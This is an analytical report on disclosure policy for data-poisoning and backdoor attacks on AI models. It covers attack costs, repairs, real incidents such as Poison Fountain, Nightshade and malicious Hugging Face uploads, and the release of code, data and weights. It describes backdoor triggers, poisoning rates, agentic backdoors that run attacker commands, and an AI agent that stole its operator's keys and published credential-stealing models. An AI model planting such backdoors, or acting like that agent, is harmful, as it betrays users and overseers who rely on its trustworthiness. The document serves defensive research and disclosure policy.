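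Reproducing a withheld attack takes computing power, though not always much. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. The smallest model in the 250-document study had 600 million parameters and was trained on about 12 billion tokens, so training it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A high-end AI chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 30 hours, at a cost of about $90 if the chip rents for $3 an hour. The 13-billion-parameter model would take the same chip about 19 months and cost about $42,000. Anyone with a modest budget could therefore repeat the small experiment, but repeated trials on a large model would be expensive for most people. Fine-tuning experiments cost far less.

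When an attacker poisons public text, the developer pays for the final training run, so computing power limits only how much the attacker can test beforehand. The attacker still has to get the text into the training data, and may then wait months for the finished model before learning whether the attack worked. Attackers face these difficulties whether they rebuild the code themselves or use a published copy, so the difficulties reduce the danger of training attacks in general more than they strengthen the case for withholding.

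Refusals by AI models affect only people who don't already have the attack code. The companies that run the most capable models can train them to decline requests to build an attack, and can close the accounts of people who keep asking. A skilled person can download a model and remove its refusals, or divide the work into steps that look harmless. Refusals therefore mostly stop unskilled people, and the exposure model suggests that withholding does the most good by keeping those people out. Withholding will become less useful as downloadable models improve.

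Withholding the code for a well-described training attack probably delays skilled attackers only briefly. If an agent can turn a paper into a working attack in a day, the description is nearly as sensitive as the code. Researchers could publish less of the method, but the DNS case shows the risks. Colleagues doubted Kaminsky's finding, administrators couldn't judge how urgent the patch was, and the effort to convince the doubters led to the leak. Readers would doubt a paper that gave only the result of a training attack more than they doubted Kaminsky, who at least had vendors ready to vouch for him.

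Researchers who have written a working attack can test how easily others could rebuild it, rather than rely on guesses from 2008 or 2019. Before publishing, they can give the draft paper to a current AI agent in a secure setting, see how long it takes to rebuild the attack, and compare its version with their own. If the agent succeeds in an afternoon, withholding the code will achieve little against anyone with similar tools, and the researchers should reconsider how much of the method the paper needs to include. If it fails, the code is probably worth withholding for now, although a later model may succeed with the same paper.

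## Who can repair a weakness in model training, and how fast

Delaying publication of an attack by a few weeks is much more useful if a repair arrives in that time. Software vendors can release a patch, but model training has no exact equivalent. Cleaning the data after a training attack does not repair a model already trained on the corrupted version.

### What could take the place of a patch

Developers and the people who supply their data have five main kinds of repair.

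| Repair | Who must act | Models already trained or downloaded | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity checks on datasets | Maintainers publish the checks and downloaders run them | No help | Harmless files that have changed are lost |
| Provenance records | Everyone who collects, edits or passes on data | Show which models used a bad source | Record-keeping at every step |
| Filtering | Whoever prepares the training data | No help until the developer retrains | Good data is lost and some poison gets through |
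| Retraining | The developer, or anyone with the weights for lighter corrections | Old copies stay as they were | From a few hours of computing to tens of millions of dollars |
| Testing finished models | The developer, the hosting site or the user | Can reveal a backdoor but not remove it | Expert time, with no guarantee of finding anything |

An integrity check usually relies on a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. The maintainer publishes the hash, and the downloader recalculates it and discards any file that doesn't match. A match shows that the file is the one the maintainer recorded, but not that it was clean to begin with.

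Provenance records show where each item of training data came from and who has changed it. They stop few attacks by themselves, but good records let a developer work out which models learned from a source later found to be malicious. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, suggest public logs of what each maintainer distributes, so that an intruder in the maintainer's systems could not send different data to different people undetected.

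Filters remove examples before training if they have features typical of backdoors, such as distinctive patterns or labels that don't fit, so they work best against attacks that resemble known ones. Filtering is hardest for general web text because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody has a trusted copy of the web to compare with a new crawl, and no trusted editor checks the changes. A developer could accept only material that appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to poison more of them, but this would also discard anything that appears only once.

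Retraining from scratch is the surest way to remove a backdoor, provided the developer has found all the poison, but it is slow. Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, at six operations per parameter per token. On 16,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rent for $3 an hour, the run would last about 65 days and cost about $75 million. A developer that first needed a month to find the poison would miss a 90-day disclosure deadline.

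Corrective fine-tuning costs far less than retraining the model, and it sometimes works. It almost eliminated one of the backdoors in the 250-document study, but other researchers have found backdoors that survived further training.

Developers can also change the training process to make future models harder to poison. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) lists what some leading defences required. One made training 3 to 12 times slower, another needed a set of 1,000 models, and a third needed two additional models and 744 lines of custom code. Even the threefold slowdown would stretch the 65-day run to more than six months. Researchers designed most of these defences for classifiers, so the figures are only a rough guide for language models.

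Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov doubt that engineers outside the largest companies would use published defences. An engineer would have to choose a defence from dozens of research papers, rebuild the training pipeline, and start again if the defence disrupted normal training. Companies that train models on someone else's cloud service often can't change the training process at all.

*Mithridates* proposes a less ambitious defense. Developers already try many training settings to find the most accurate model, and the paper adds resistance to backdoors as a second goal of that search. In its experiments, this multiplied the amount of poisoned data an attacker needed by three to five, with a slight loss of accuracy. If the same factor applied to the 250-document attack, which nobody has shown, the attacker would need 750 to 1,250 documents. That would be a real obstacle for an outsider who struggles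 to get each document into the dataset, but hardly one for an insider.

Testing is the main protection for someone who has only a downloaded model. They can search for inputs that make it behave strangely, or watch for such inputs while it is in use. Finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe, because the tester may never try the input that triggers the bad behavior. A developer that knows the trigger can block it in its own online service within days, but people who run downloaded copies have to block it themselves.

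### The disclosure to dataset maintainers

Carlini and colleagues' paper is the closest thing in model training to an ordinary software disclosure. The researchers studied ten public image datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the pictures, so someone who gains control of an address can change what the next user downloads. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. They did not poison any data.

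The researchers could identify who was responsible for this weakness. They contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested publishing a hash for every image. Six of the datasets now come with hashes. Four are LAION datasets and two are Google's Conceptual Captions datasets, so only two organisations made these changes.

Publishing hashes protects only people whose software checks them. Two of the older datasets already had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. They therefore wrote a hash-checking option for img2dataset, which accounted for about three-quarters of the download requests they observed. Much like a software patch, this change to one program could protect most users, provided they turned the option on.

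The protection can exclude much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in one Conceptual Captions dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million exactly matched the originals, so a user who insisted on exact matches would lose 62 per cent of the images still available. Websites often resize or re-encode pictures, and a strict hash can't distinguish this from tampering. A looser check that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker could design an image to pass it.

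Carlini and colleagues also told Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, about a related problem. Many training sets come from periodic copies of Wikipedia, and a copy can preserve a malicious edit that volunteers soon remove from the site. The researchers proposed holding each copy for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that volunteers reverse about 50 per cent of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so the wait would cut the number that survive to a fifth. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem, but the paper reports no change in how Wikipedia makes its copies.

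The lesson did not spread far beyond the people whom the researchers contacted. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had the same weakness and no hashes. The repairs also did not help people who had already downloaded the data. The researchers had recorded more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned, and a maintainer has no way to send those users a corrected copy.

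### Weaknesses with no single vendor

Some weaknesses in a training pipeline are ordinary software flaws. *A "Critical Supply Chain Attack" on the PyTorch Infrastructure Raises Concerns* describes how the security engineers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski broke into the systems used to develop PyTorch, a popular library for training models. They meant no harm and earned a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw. Researchers who find such flaws in smaller projects can report them to the bounty platform huntr. It has covered only open-source AI and machine-learning projects since November 2023, according to *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024).

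The weakness in the 250-document study has no single owner who can repair it. Learning from a small number of examples is part of what makes language models useful. LAION could publish hashes for its own datasets because it maintains them, but no one maintains the web as a whole.

When a flaw affects a few known vendors, researchers can arrange an embargo, in which everyone agrees to keep the flaw secret until a fixed date. The security blogger Jericho (2026) explains in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* that without one, the first vendor to release a fix may reveal the flaw in another vendor's unpatched product. An embargo needs a manageable list of members. For a weakness in learning itself, the list would include every company, university and hobbyist that trains models on public data, and telling all of them would amount to publishing it.

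### Trojan Source and Bad Characters

Even when researchers can list the affected suppliers, AI companies may respond differently from software companies. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge saw this in 2021, when they disclosed two related attacks that exploited the difference between how text looks on a screen and how a computer reads it. Trojan Source could make program code look harmless to a human reviewer while the computer followed different instructions. Bad Characters used similar tricks to mislead language systems, such as machine translators. Bad Characters was mostly about finished models, so it is better evidence of how AI suppliers treat reports than of how hard a training attack is to repair.

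The Trojan Source researchers contacted 19 suppliers of development tools, starting on 25 July 2021, and set a 99-day embargo. *Trojan Source*, their paper on the attack, reports that all 19 confirmed receipt and nine eventually committed to a patch. The code-sharing sites GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket changed their displays to show the hidden characters, as did the editors Visual Studio Code and Emacs. The maintainers of compilers, the programs that turn source code into runnable software, were more divided. The Rust compiler now rejects the suspicious characters, and GCC, a widely used compiler for C, warns about them. The team behind LLVM, another set of compiler tools, put the check in a separate program to avoid slowing compilation. Java's maintainers thought code editors should deal with the problem.

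Suppliers often closed a report immediately if the flaw did not match a familiar type. Reports that named specific products at risk got better results. CERT/CC accepted the case on the day the researchers reported it, gave the suppliers a shared discussion board, and added three more vendors. While searching public code for earlier uses of the attack, however, the researchers found that two recipients of their confidential reports had been experimenting with it in public despite the embargo.

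The suppliers of language systems did much less than the development-tool teams. The Cambridge security researchers notified four of these suppliers, according to *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*, a post on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. By the time of a talk in 2022, only Google had done anything, whereas most of the development-tool teams had acted, some after prodding. The researchers later heard that Microsoft was working on a fix.

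The post suggests three possible reasons. Data scientists and compiler writers may have different attitudes to security. Large models take longer and cost more to rebuild, test and release. Journalists were less interested in attacks on machine learning, so the suppliers felt less pressure.

The cost of rebuilding models can't be the whole explanation, because suppliers could have removed many of the deceptive characters from the text before it reached the model, although doing this carelessly can damage legitimate text in some languages. That makes the other two reasons more plausible, but we can't distinguish between them from this comparison. It includes only four language suppliers, and a hidden flaw in widely used software may have seemed more urgent than a bad translation.

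In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues showed that similar tricks also worked on the Google and Bing search engines, so a company that fixes one product may still have the problem in another.

Researchers reporting a training attack can expect some of the same difficulties. Their finding is unlikely to match a familiar type of flaw, and the person who reads the report may have no authority over training. Coordinating with many recipients is also a lot of work. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022) describes vendors that each insisted on a different channel, from web forms to encrypted email, and open-source projects with no way to receive a confidential report.

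### What AI vendors accept reports about

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these, 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18 per cent had a policy that mentioned AI risks. Companies that supply models did better, with 48 per cent mentioning AI and only 8 per cent lacking a channel. Data science and machine-learning platforms did worst, with 68 per cent lacking a channel. Other companies use these platforms to build models, so someone who finds a flaw in a training tool may have no public way to report it.

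Among 264 vendors, only seven had policies that mentioned data poisoning. Six accepted reports of it and one excluded them. For jailbreaks, three policies accepted reports and eight excluded them. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because each one affects only the user's own session and because preventing all of them may be impossible. Poisoned data can harm every user, which may explain why vendors take it more seriously, but seven policies are too few to establish a pattern.

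Accepting a report is also much easier than repairing the weakness. OpenAI excludes some problems with model behaviour from its bounty programme because they "cannot be fixed directly". The same reasoning applies to a weakness that comes from how models learn, though OpenAI was not writing about poisoning. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that ordinary bug reports go to software engineers and AI bug reports go to data scientists, who may have to retrain a model to act on them.

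Many AI products also run on another company's model. A researcher might report a backdoor to the company that sells a chatbot, even though only the model's developer can remove it. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward such reports or disclose whose models they use.

A vendor with no policy on AI flaws may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed AI flaws that its policy does not mention. But reports do not always make a difference. In *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), organisations that received private warnings fixed serious flaws at the same rate as those that received none.

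The survey covers policies up to August 2025. At least 20 companies made AI-related changes to their policies in 2024, and more than 15 did so in the first eight months of 2025, so more than 18 per cent may mention AI by now. The best-known changes of 2026, the shorter deadlines from Project Zero and Anthropic, are about software flaws. They depend on a vendor being able to produce a patch in 30 to 60 days, which is less time than the retraining run in the example above would take.

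### When a 90-day deadline makes sense

A 90-day deadline suits a training attack when the researchers can identify someone who can complete a repair in about that time. This is usually the case for a flaw in training software or a weakness in how a single dataset is distributed. Maintainers can add hashes and toolmakers can add a check without retraining anything. The deadline also gives them a reason to act, because users will soon be able to see whether they have.

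Ninety days is too long to wait before warning the public about a tampered model on a hosting site. The site can remove the model in a day, but people who have already downloaded it will keep using it until somebody warns them. Researchers should give the site a few days at most and then name the model publicly. They can do this without explaining how to reproduce the tampering.

If researchers find a backdoor in one company's model, the company may be able to block the trigger or withdraw the model within days but need several months to investigate the data and train a replacement. It would be reasonable to set an early deadline for the temporary protection and a later one, based on the training schedule, for the full repair. If the weights are public, users need to hear about the problem by the early deadline, because the company can't protect their copies.

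A 90-day deadline makes little sense for a weakness shared by all models that learn from public text. No particular developer is responsible for meeting it, and customers can't easily punish one that does nothing if its rivals have the same weakness. Researchers can still warn the largest developers a few weeks before publication so that those developers can start checking their data, but a complete repair by then is unlikely. The weakness will probably still be there after 90 days, so the date alone would be a poor reason to release code that the researchers had initially considered too dangerous to publish. They could instead set a date to review the decision and check whether anyone has built a working defence or published a version of the attack.

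## Whether published training attacks have been used

If publishing training attacks is dangerous, someone will probably use one eventually. Several groups have tried to corrupt the material that AI models learn from or search. Whether researchers should withhold code depends partly on whether these attempts measurably changed a model, whether the people behind them got the idea from published research, and whether they used code that researchers had released.

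### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a service that generates an endless supply of flawed text and code for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Participating website owners direct visiting crawlers to it. Landymore's *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026) covered it in January 2026, a week after its launch. A source told The Register, a technology news site, that the organisers work for major American AI companies. On their website, the organisers call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and say they want to "inflict damage" on it. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes a milder aim, to draw attention to how vulnerable these systems are.

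The organisers reportedly drew on the 250-document study, published three months earlier. If so, they used its finding rather than its code, which Souly and colleagues never released. The study is also a poor guide to what Poison Fountain can do. Its poisoned documents taught models to react to a rare trigger phrase, so the clean data probably contained little to contradict them. Poison Fountain's errors have no trigger, and models also train on a vast amount of correct text and working code on the same subjects. There is little reason to expect 250 documents containing such errors to make a large model noticeably worse.

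The goals also differ. Poison Fountain's organisers want to make models worse in general and have announced this publicly, whereas someone installing a backdoor wants the model to show one chosen behaviour without anyone noticing.

The best evidence about Poison Fountain's reach comes from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched Common Crawl's public web archive for the output of several tools used against AI crawlers. In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, they found 14 pages from Poison Fountain, all from the developer's own site. They also checked one independent site that served its output, and the archive had no record of it. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could check only sites that people had disclosed, and AI companies do not publish what their own crawlers collect.

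Some of the poison may also be harmless. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, three annotators examined 322 samples of Poison Fountain's output and found errors in only 68 per cent of them. The researchers did not train a model on any of the output, so the study gives no evidence that the project has affected one.

Another tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages to waste their time. A search of more than 443 million documents found one of its pages in FineWeb, a public dataset that developers use for pretraining. FineWeb's source crawls end in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so this search could not have found Poison Fountain's pages.

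Poison Fountain shows how a ready-made attack can attract participants. Website owners can take part without knowing how to write poisoned data, because the developer generates it for them and provides instructions for common web servers. The developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and each took effect without any work by the website owners. A separate tool, Miasma, also sends crawlers to Poison Fountain. A written description alone would probably have attracted fewer participants.

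Even so, the project seems to depend heavily on one person. The developer wrote 54 per cent of the posts in its Reddit forum whose authors Zhang and colleagues could identify. Claims that the service worked appeared in 39.5 per cent of the forum's threads and doubts in 16.3 per cent, but these figures don't measure whether it worked.

### Nightshade

In early 2024, a University of Chicago laboratory led by Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng released a working training attack called Nightshade as a free app for Windows and Mac. The software makes small changes to an image so that a model trained on it learns the wrong thing about the subject. According to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), a model trained on enough altered pictures of cats might draw a chair when asked for a cat.

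*Nightshade* (2023) sets out the reasons. Artists who didn't want AI companies to train on their work could only join opt-out lists or post requests not to copy it. Companies could ignore both, and nobody could reliably check whether they had. MediaNama (2024) quotes the developers as saying that their goal was to make training on unlicensed data more expensive, not to break models. They hoped the added expense would push companies to pay for licences.

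Withholding the software would have defeated that purpose, since the threat depends on many image owners having it. The laboratory informed Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, which makes image generators, before the final paper came out. In AIPressRoom's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, a repost of an MIT Technology Review article, Zhao admits that people might misuse the technique but argues that they would need thousands of poisoned images to do real damage to larger models.

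Artists downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days and more than two million times by March 2025. In the laboratory's tests on Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image generator, 200 poisoned images corrupted the model's images for a chosen word more than 90 per cent of the time. Poisoning 250 subjects with 100 images each, or 25,000 in all, made the model's output nearly as bad as random noise on two standard measures.

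But the researchers ran these tests on copies they had trained themselves, and controlled how much poison went in. Neither their paper nor the later profiles in Chicago magazine and University of Chicago Magazine (*Poisoning the machine*) report a measured effect on a commercial model.

The download figures don't show whether any model has been trained on pictures altered with Nightshade. Someone who downloads it still has to alter their pictures and post them online, and an AI company then has to collect the pictures and train on them. The protection also may not last. Nightshade's developers expected companies to find ways around it, and UTSA's *Researchers show AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk* (2025) reports that artists who use it remain exposed.

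The release of Nightshade is the closest thing to a large trial of publishing a working training attack. It has been downloaded two million times without causing obvious damage, so a lack of code may not be the main obstacle to such attacks. Getting enough poisoned material into one company's training data seems harder, at least for people who act separately. However, a company whose model was damaged would have little reason to announce it, and artists who want to protect their pictures may behave differently from criminals with the same software.

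### False answers from live search

Some apparent poisoning of chatbots does not involve training. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that spreads absurd stories for AI systems to pick up. For a time, its posts caused the search engine DuckDuckGo to display an AI summary stating that President Trump had died of rabies.

Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters. Less than a day later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim.

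Training probably doesn't explain the false answer in Schneier's post, despite the post's title. Developers take months to collect data, train a model and release it, so an answer that changes within a day almost certainly comes from a live web search. The chatbot finds the false page and summarises it, without any change to the model's weights. Investigators can check by turning off search and asking again. If the false answer disappears, the model probably hadn't learned it.

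These cases show that people will try to manipulate AI systems and can succeed with little effort. They also give reason to doubt that such people need code for training attacks, because someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a falsehood can get results faster by publishing a web page than by attacking the training pipeline.

### Backdoors and malware in shared models

Attackers can publish their own models instead of influencing someone else's training. They can do this on Hugging Face, a website where people share models, and several reports from November 2026 describe malicious uploads there.

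For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Five were malicious, about one in 650,000, and users had downloaded them 2,428 times. The "victims" in the title are downloads, which do not show that anyone ran the files.

According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), two of the five repositories contained a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the user's computer. The other three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, another source of downloadable models.

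In the same month, the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that stole passwords and other credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent first stole its own operator's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the agent had stolen anything from a real victim.

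These attackers put malicious code or instructions in the files that people download with a model. They did not train the model to behave badly, and one of the fake models had no weights. Security companies sometimes treat the two threats as one. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* cites malware in a popular Hugging Face repository as evidence that data poisoning is no longer theoretical, although it also reports finding no figure for how often data poisoning happens.

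Well-documented cases of criminals or spies training a backdoor into a model are hard to find. The usual examples come from research, such as PoisonGPT, a model that researchers deliberately compromised. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning* (2025) says that researchers have shown data poisoning to be practical in real-world settings. It cites an experiment in which they replaced 0.001 per cent of a dataset's tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models became more likely to repeat harmful errors. This is evidence that an attacker could poison a model, but not that any attacker has done so.

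| Case | Attempt to affect training | Measured effect | Link to published research | Use of released attack code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | Yes | None on any model | Reported link to the 250-document study | None from that study |
| Nightshade | Yes, by many separate users | Only on the laboratory's own test models | Direct | Yes, as its authors intended |
| False claims in AI search | Not shown | Temporary false answers | None reported | None reported |
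| Hugging Face malware | No | Downloads counted, victims unknown | None to research on training attacks | No training attack involved |

None of these cases shows an outsider covertly installing a chosen behaviour through training. Nightshade is the only one in which people used a training attack that researchers had released.

### How much the lack of confirmed cases proves

Someone who installs a backdoor tries to keep it hidden until they need it, so a successful attack may never become public. A person interviewed by Fortune (2025) worried about models that become less helpful when they detect signs that a user belongs to a particular group. He said a model that is merely handicapped is harder to notice than one that stops responding.

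Software attacks are easier to count than training attacks, because decoys and intrusion detection systems record even failed attempts. Düzgün could scan millions of model files for malicious code. But a backdoor planted during training has no separate code to scan for, because it is part of the same weights that produce the model's ordinary answers.

As a hypothetical example, suppose attackers have installed either 20 backdoors or none, and someone considers the two equally likely before checking the news. If each backdoor has had a 2 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that all 20 have stayed secret is 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent.

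| Chance that each backdoor becomes public | Chance that all 20 stay secret | Probability of 20 backdoors, given no public case |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 40% |
| 5% | 36% | 26% |
| 20% | 1% | 1% |

If each backdoor had a 2 per cent chance of being discovered, the absence of known cases would only lower the probability that 20 exist from 50 to 40 per cent. If the chance were 20 per cent, the absence of known cases would nearly rule out 20 backdoors. Nobody knows the real chance of discovery, and it probably differs between a model that thousands of researchers can download and one that its developer keeps private.

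The absence of failed attempts is better evidence that few people are trying to install backdoors. If many were, some would be clumsy and might boast about it, alert a colleague, or leave poisoned pages in a public archive. Zhang and colleagues used a timestamp accurate to the second to match the Nepenthes page in FineWeb to its archived copy, so investigators who know which site to suspect can sometimes trace planted text, but only in public datasets.

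There are also reasons to think that attempts really are rare. An outsider who wants to poison web data needs pages where they can add text, and Graf and colleagues found comment sections on only 3.4 per cent of 181,857 sampled pages. The attacker then has to wait for a developer to train on the data, which may never happen, whereas malware can work as soon as someone opens a file. This would help explain why criminals who could upload any model to Hugging Face chose malware. However, scanners are much better at finding malware than backdoors, so the reported cases exaggerate this preference.

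Other attackers may be more patient. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers someone who makes advanced AI systems secretly loyal to them and later uses those systems to seize power. That person would have strong reason to stay hidden for years and could probably afford to develop an attack without using published code.

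The lack of confirmed cases is therefore better evidence that amateurs haven't used these attacks than that skilled, well-funded groups haven't. Amateurs would also benefit most from released code. There may be little evidence of amateur attacks because researchers withheld their code, because poisoned data is hard to deliver, or because few amateurs want to install a backdoor. The cases reported so far aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

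## What code, poisoned data and trained weights give to defenders and attackers

Too few real attacks have been documented to show how much harm a released training attack would do, but researchers can still work out what each part of a release would let people do. Code, poisoned data and trained weights help defenders in different ways and save attackers different kinds of work.

### Code

A defender with the attack code can repeat the attack on another model, with more clean data or a new filter, and find out when a defence stops working. Published poisoned data and trained weights are fixed, so on their own they only let a defender test a defence against one version of the attack.

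Released code gives an attacker the small decisions that papers leave out. How much work this saves depends on which part of the code is new, because much of a training pipeline is already public. For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained their models with the published code for OLMo, an open language model. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues adapted open-source training pipelines. The new part is usually the program that writes the poisoned documents. Researchers who withhold everything also withhold ordinary training and testing code, which would help defenders check the result and give attackers little they don't already have.

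Hu and colleagues have made their code public, although their attack is more dangerous than the one in the 250-document study. They poisoned the pretraining data of small models, then used clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent could run an attacker's command on the user's machine. With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93 per cent of test prompts for one trigger. For another trigger, the figure was 10 per cent.

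A defender with the code could pretrain that model again for about $5,000, at the chip speed and price used in the earlier examples. An attacker could do the same, but few people would want to use the resulting small model. To affect someone else's model, the attacker would still have to get the poisoned text into its training data. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the 100-billion-token dataset contained roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. If about 0.13 per cent of attempts succeed, as Graf and colleagues estimated for one route, placing that many would take about 385 million attempts, with or without the code.

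Code is more useful to an attacker who plans to give the model away. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in image models that other people download and fine-tune. They published their code but no backdoored models, to reduce the risk of misuse. Withholding the models protects people who might have downloaded one by mistake, but it does much less to stop an attacker, who can run the code on an existing image model to make another without having to pretrain one.

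The same release includes code that defenders can use to find out why a defence failed and whether a revised version does better, which they could not learn from the paper alone. Jin and colleagues tested seven defences, and six failed to remove the backdoor reliably or made the model much less useful. One of the six appeared to filter out triggered images but also rejected 79 to 89 per cent of clean ones. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, identified all five backdoored versions of CLIP, the type of image model it was designed for. It cut the attack's success rate to about 2 per cent and left the models 95 per cent accurate on clean images.

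### Poisoned data

To test a filter, a defender needs to measure what share of the poisoned examples it catches and how much clean data it removes. If every team makes its own poisoned examples, nobody can tell whether the best result came from the best filter or the easiest test. A shared set of poisoned examples solves this problem by letting every team run the same test.

Outsiders without the poisoned data lose the benefit of how its examples were chosen. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose which training examples to poison when attacking models that analyse computer programs. In one test with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, the chosen examples raised the attack's success rate 14 percentage points above that of an unpoisoned model, compared with 4 points for randomly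 chosen examples.

Lee and colleagues tested no defences, and they say their experiments don't show whether the chosen examples are easier or harder to detect than random ones. Another team could check this fairly easily with both sets of poisoned data, but Lee and colleagues will keep the data and the trained models private. They also report that success rates vary widely between runs when very little data is poisoned, which makes independent replication more valuable.

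Attackers may be able to use published poisoned data as it is, without writing any code. For example, they could add poisoned fine-tuning examples to a larger dataset and upload the combined dataset under a harmless-sounding name. Poisoned text could also spread by accident if researchers post it where web crawlers can collect it.

But developers can easily recognise published poison by searching their training data for exact copies of it and for the published trigger. An attacker who changes the examples to avoid this search has to do some of the work that the release would have saved. This protection only works if developers run the search, and many might not, just as few download scripts checked the hashes of image datasets.

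Withholding poisoned data achieves little if the published code can recreate it. Zhang and colleagues designed their code so that anyone who ran it would get an exact copy of their poisoned data. The files were so large that they considered publishing only checksums instead.

Sometimes a written description of an attack is enough to reproduce it. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that a single poisoned example can install a backdoor in certain simple models. Because a proof has to state its conditions exactly, their theorem specifies the example, and withholding the code would protect almost nobody.

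### Trained weights

Researchers who build backdoor detectors need trained weights most, because they have to study models known to contain a backdoor, preferably alongside clean copies of the same models.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) gave the same triggered prompts to clean and backdoored versions of a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many individual features, to find the features that differed most between the two versions. Some of these features recurred across backdoors with different triggers and behaviours.

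The team then trained a detector on one backdoor and applied it, unchanged, to others. They measured how often it scored a triggered prompt higher than a clean one. Across six models, the averages ranged from 60 to 81 per cent, where guessing would give 50. These results are useful evidence that the backdoors share a pattern, but the detector is far from reliable. Suppressing the shared features during training worked better in some cases. It cut one backdoor's success rate from 95 to 3 per cent, but another's only from 32 to 29.

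Mahmoud and colleagues say they release the code that finds and evaluates the features, but not the backdoored models or the poisoned data. They suggest that others rebuild the models from attack methods that are already public. A team that gets a different result this way won't know whether the detector is less reliable than reported or the rebuilt models differ from the originals. The policy also works only because earlier researchers published their attacks. If those researchers had all withheld them, Mahmoud and colleagues would have had to develop their own attacks before studying detection.

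The defensive code carries some risk too. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows which features defenders monitor could try to design a backdoor that avoids those features.

Zhang and colleagues planned a much larger release of 105 trained models, covering seven poisoning settings and five model sizes, with a copy saved after each of three training stages. Other researchers could have used them to follow a backdoor from pretraining through post-training. Pretraining the 35 underlying models again would cost about $130,000 at the same chip speed and price, more than many university groups could spend on one test set.

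Zhang and colleagues' models would be of little use to most attackers. They were trained on about 5 per cent of the usual OLMo data, so they would make poor assistants, and few people would download one for a real product. A backdoored version of a popular, capable model is more dangerous because people have a reason to use it. A warning label helps only until someone uploads a copy without it. A hosting site can block exact copies of a known file, but even a lightly fine-tuned copy no longer matches that file.

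Detectors also need varied examples. Mahmoud and colleagues found weaker results for a backdoor made by editing weights directly, and they warn that a detector built from unrepresentative backdoors may miss others. A research agenda on secret loyalties, in which a model covertly serves a particular person or group, calls for shared test models under disclosure standards. Teams would then not have to build their own, and their detectors would be easier to compare. The organisers would need to keep some triggers secret until teams had submitted their results, so that teams could not tune their detectors to the known answers.

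### What the authors chose to release

The table gives the authors' own statements about their releases.

| Study | Code | Poisoned data | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Promised | Recreated by the promised code | 105 promised |
| Souly and colleagues, 2025 | Withheld | Withheld | No mention in the ethics statement |
| Jin and colleagues, 2026 | Public | Made from public datasets | Withheld |
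| Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026 | Analysis code only | Withheld | Withheld |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | No mention in the ethics section | Withheld | Withheld |
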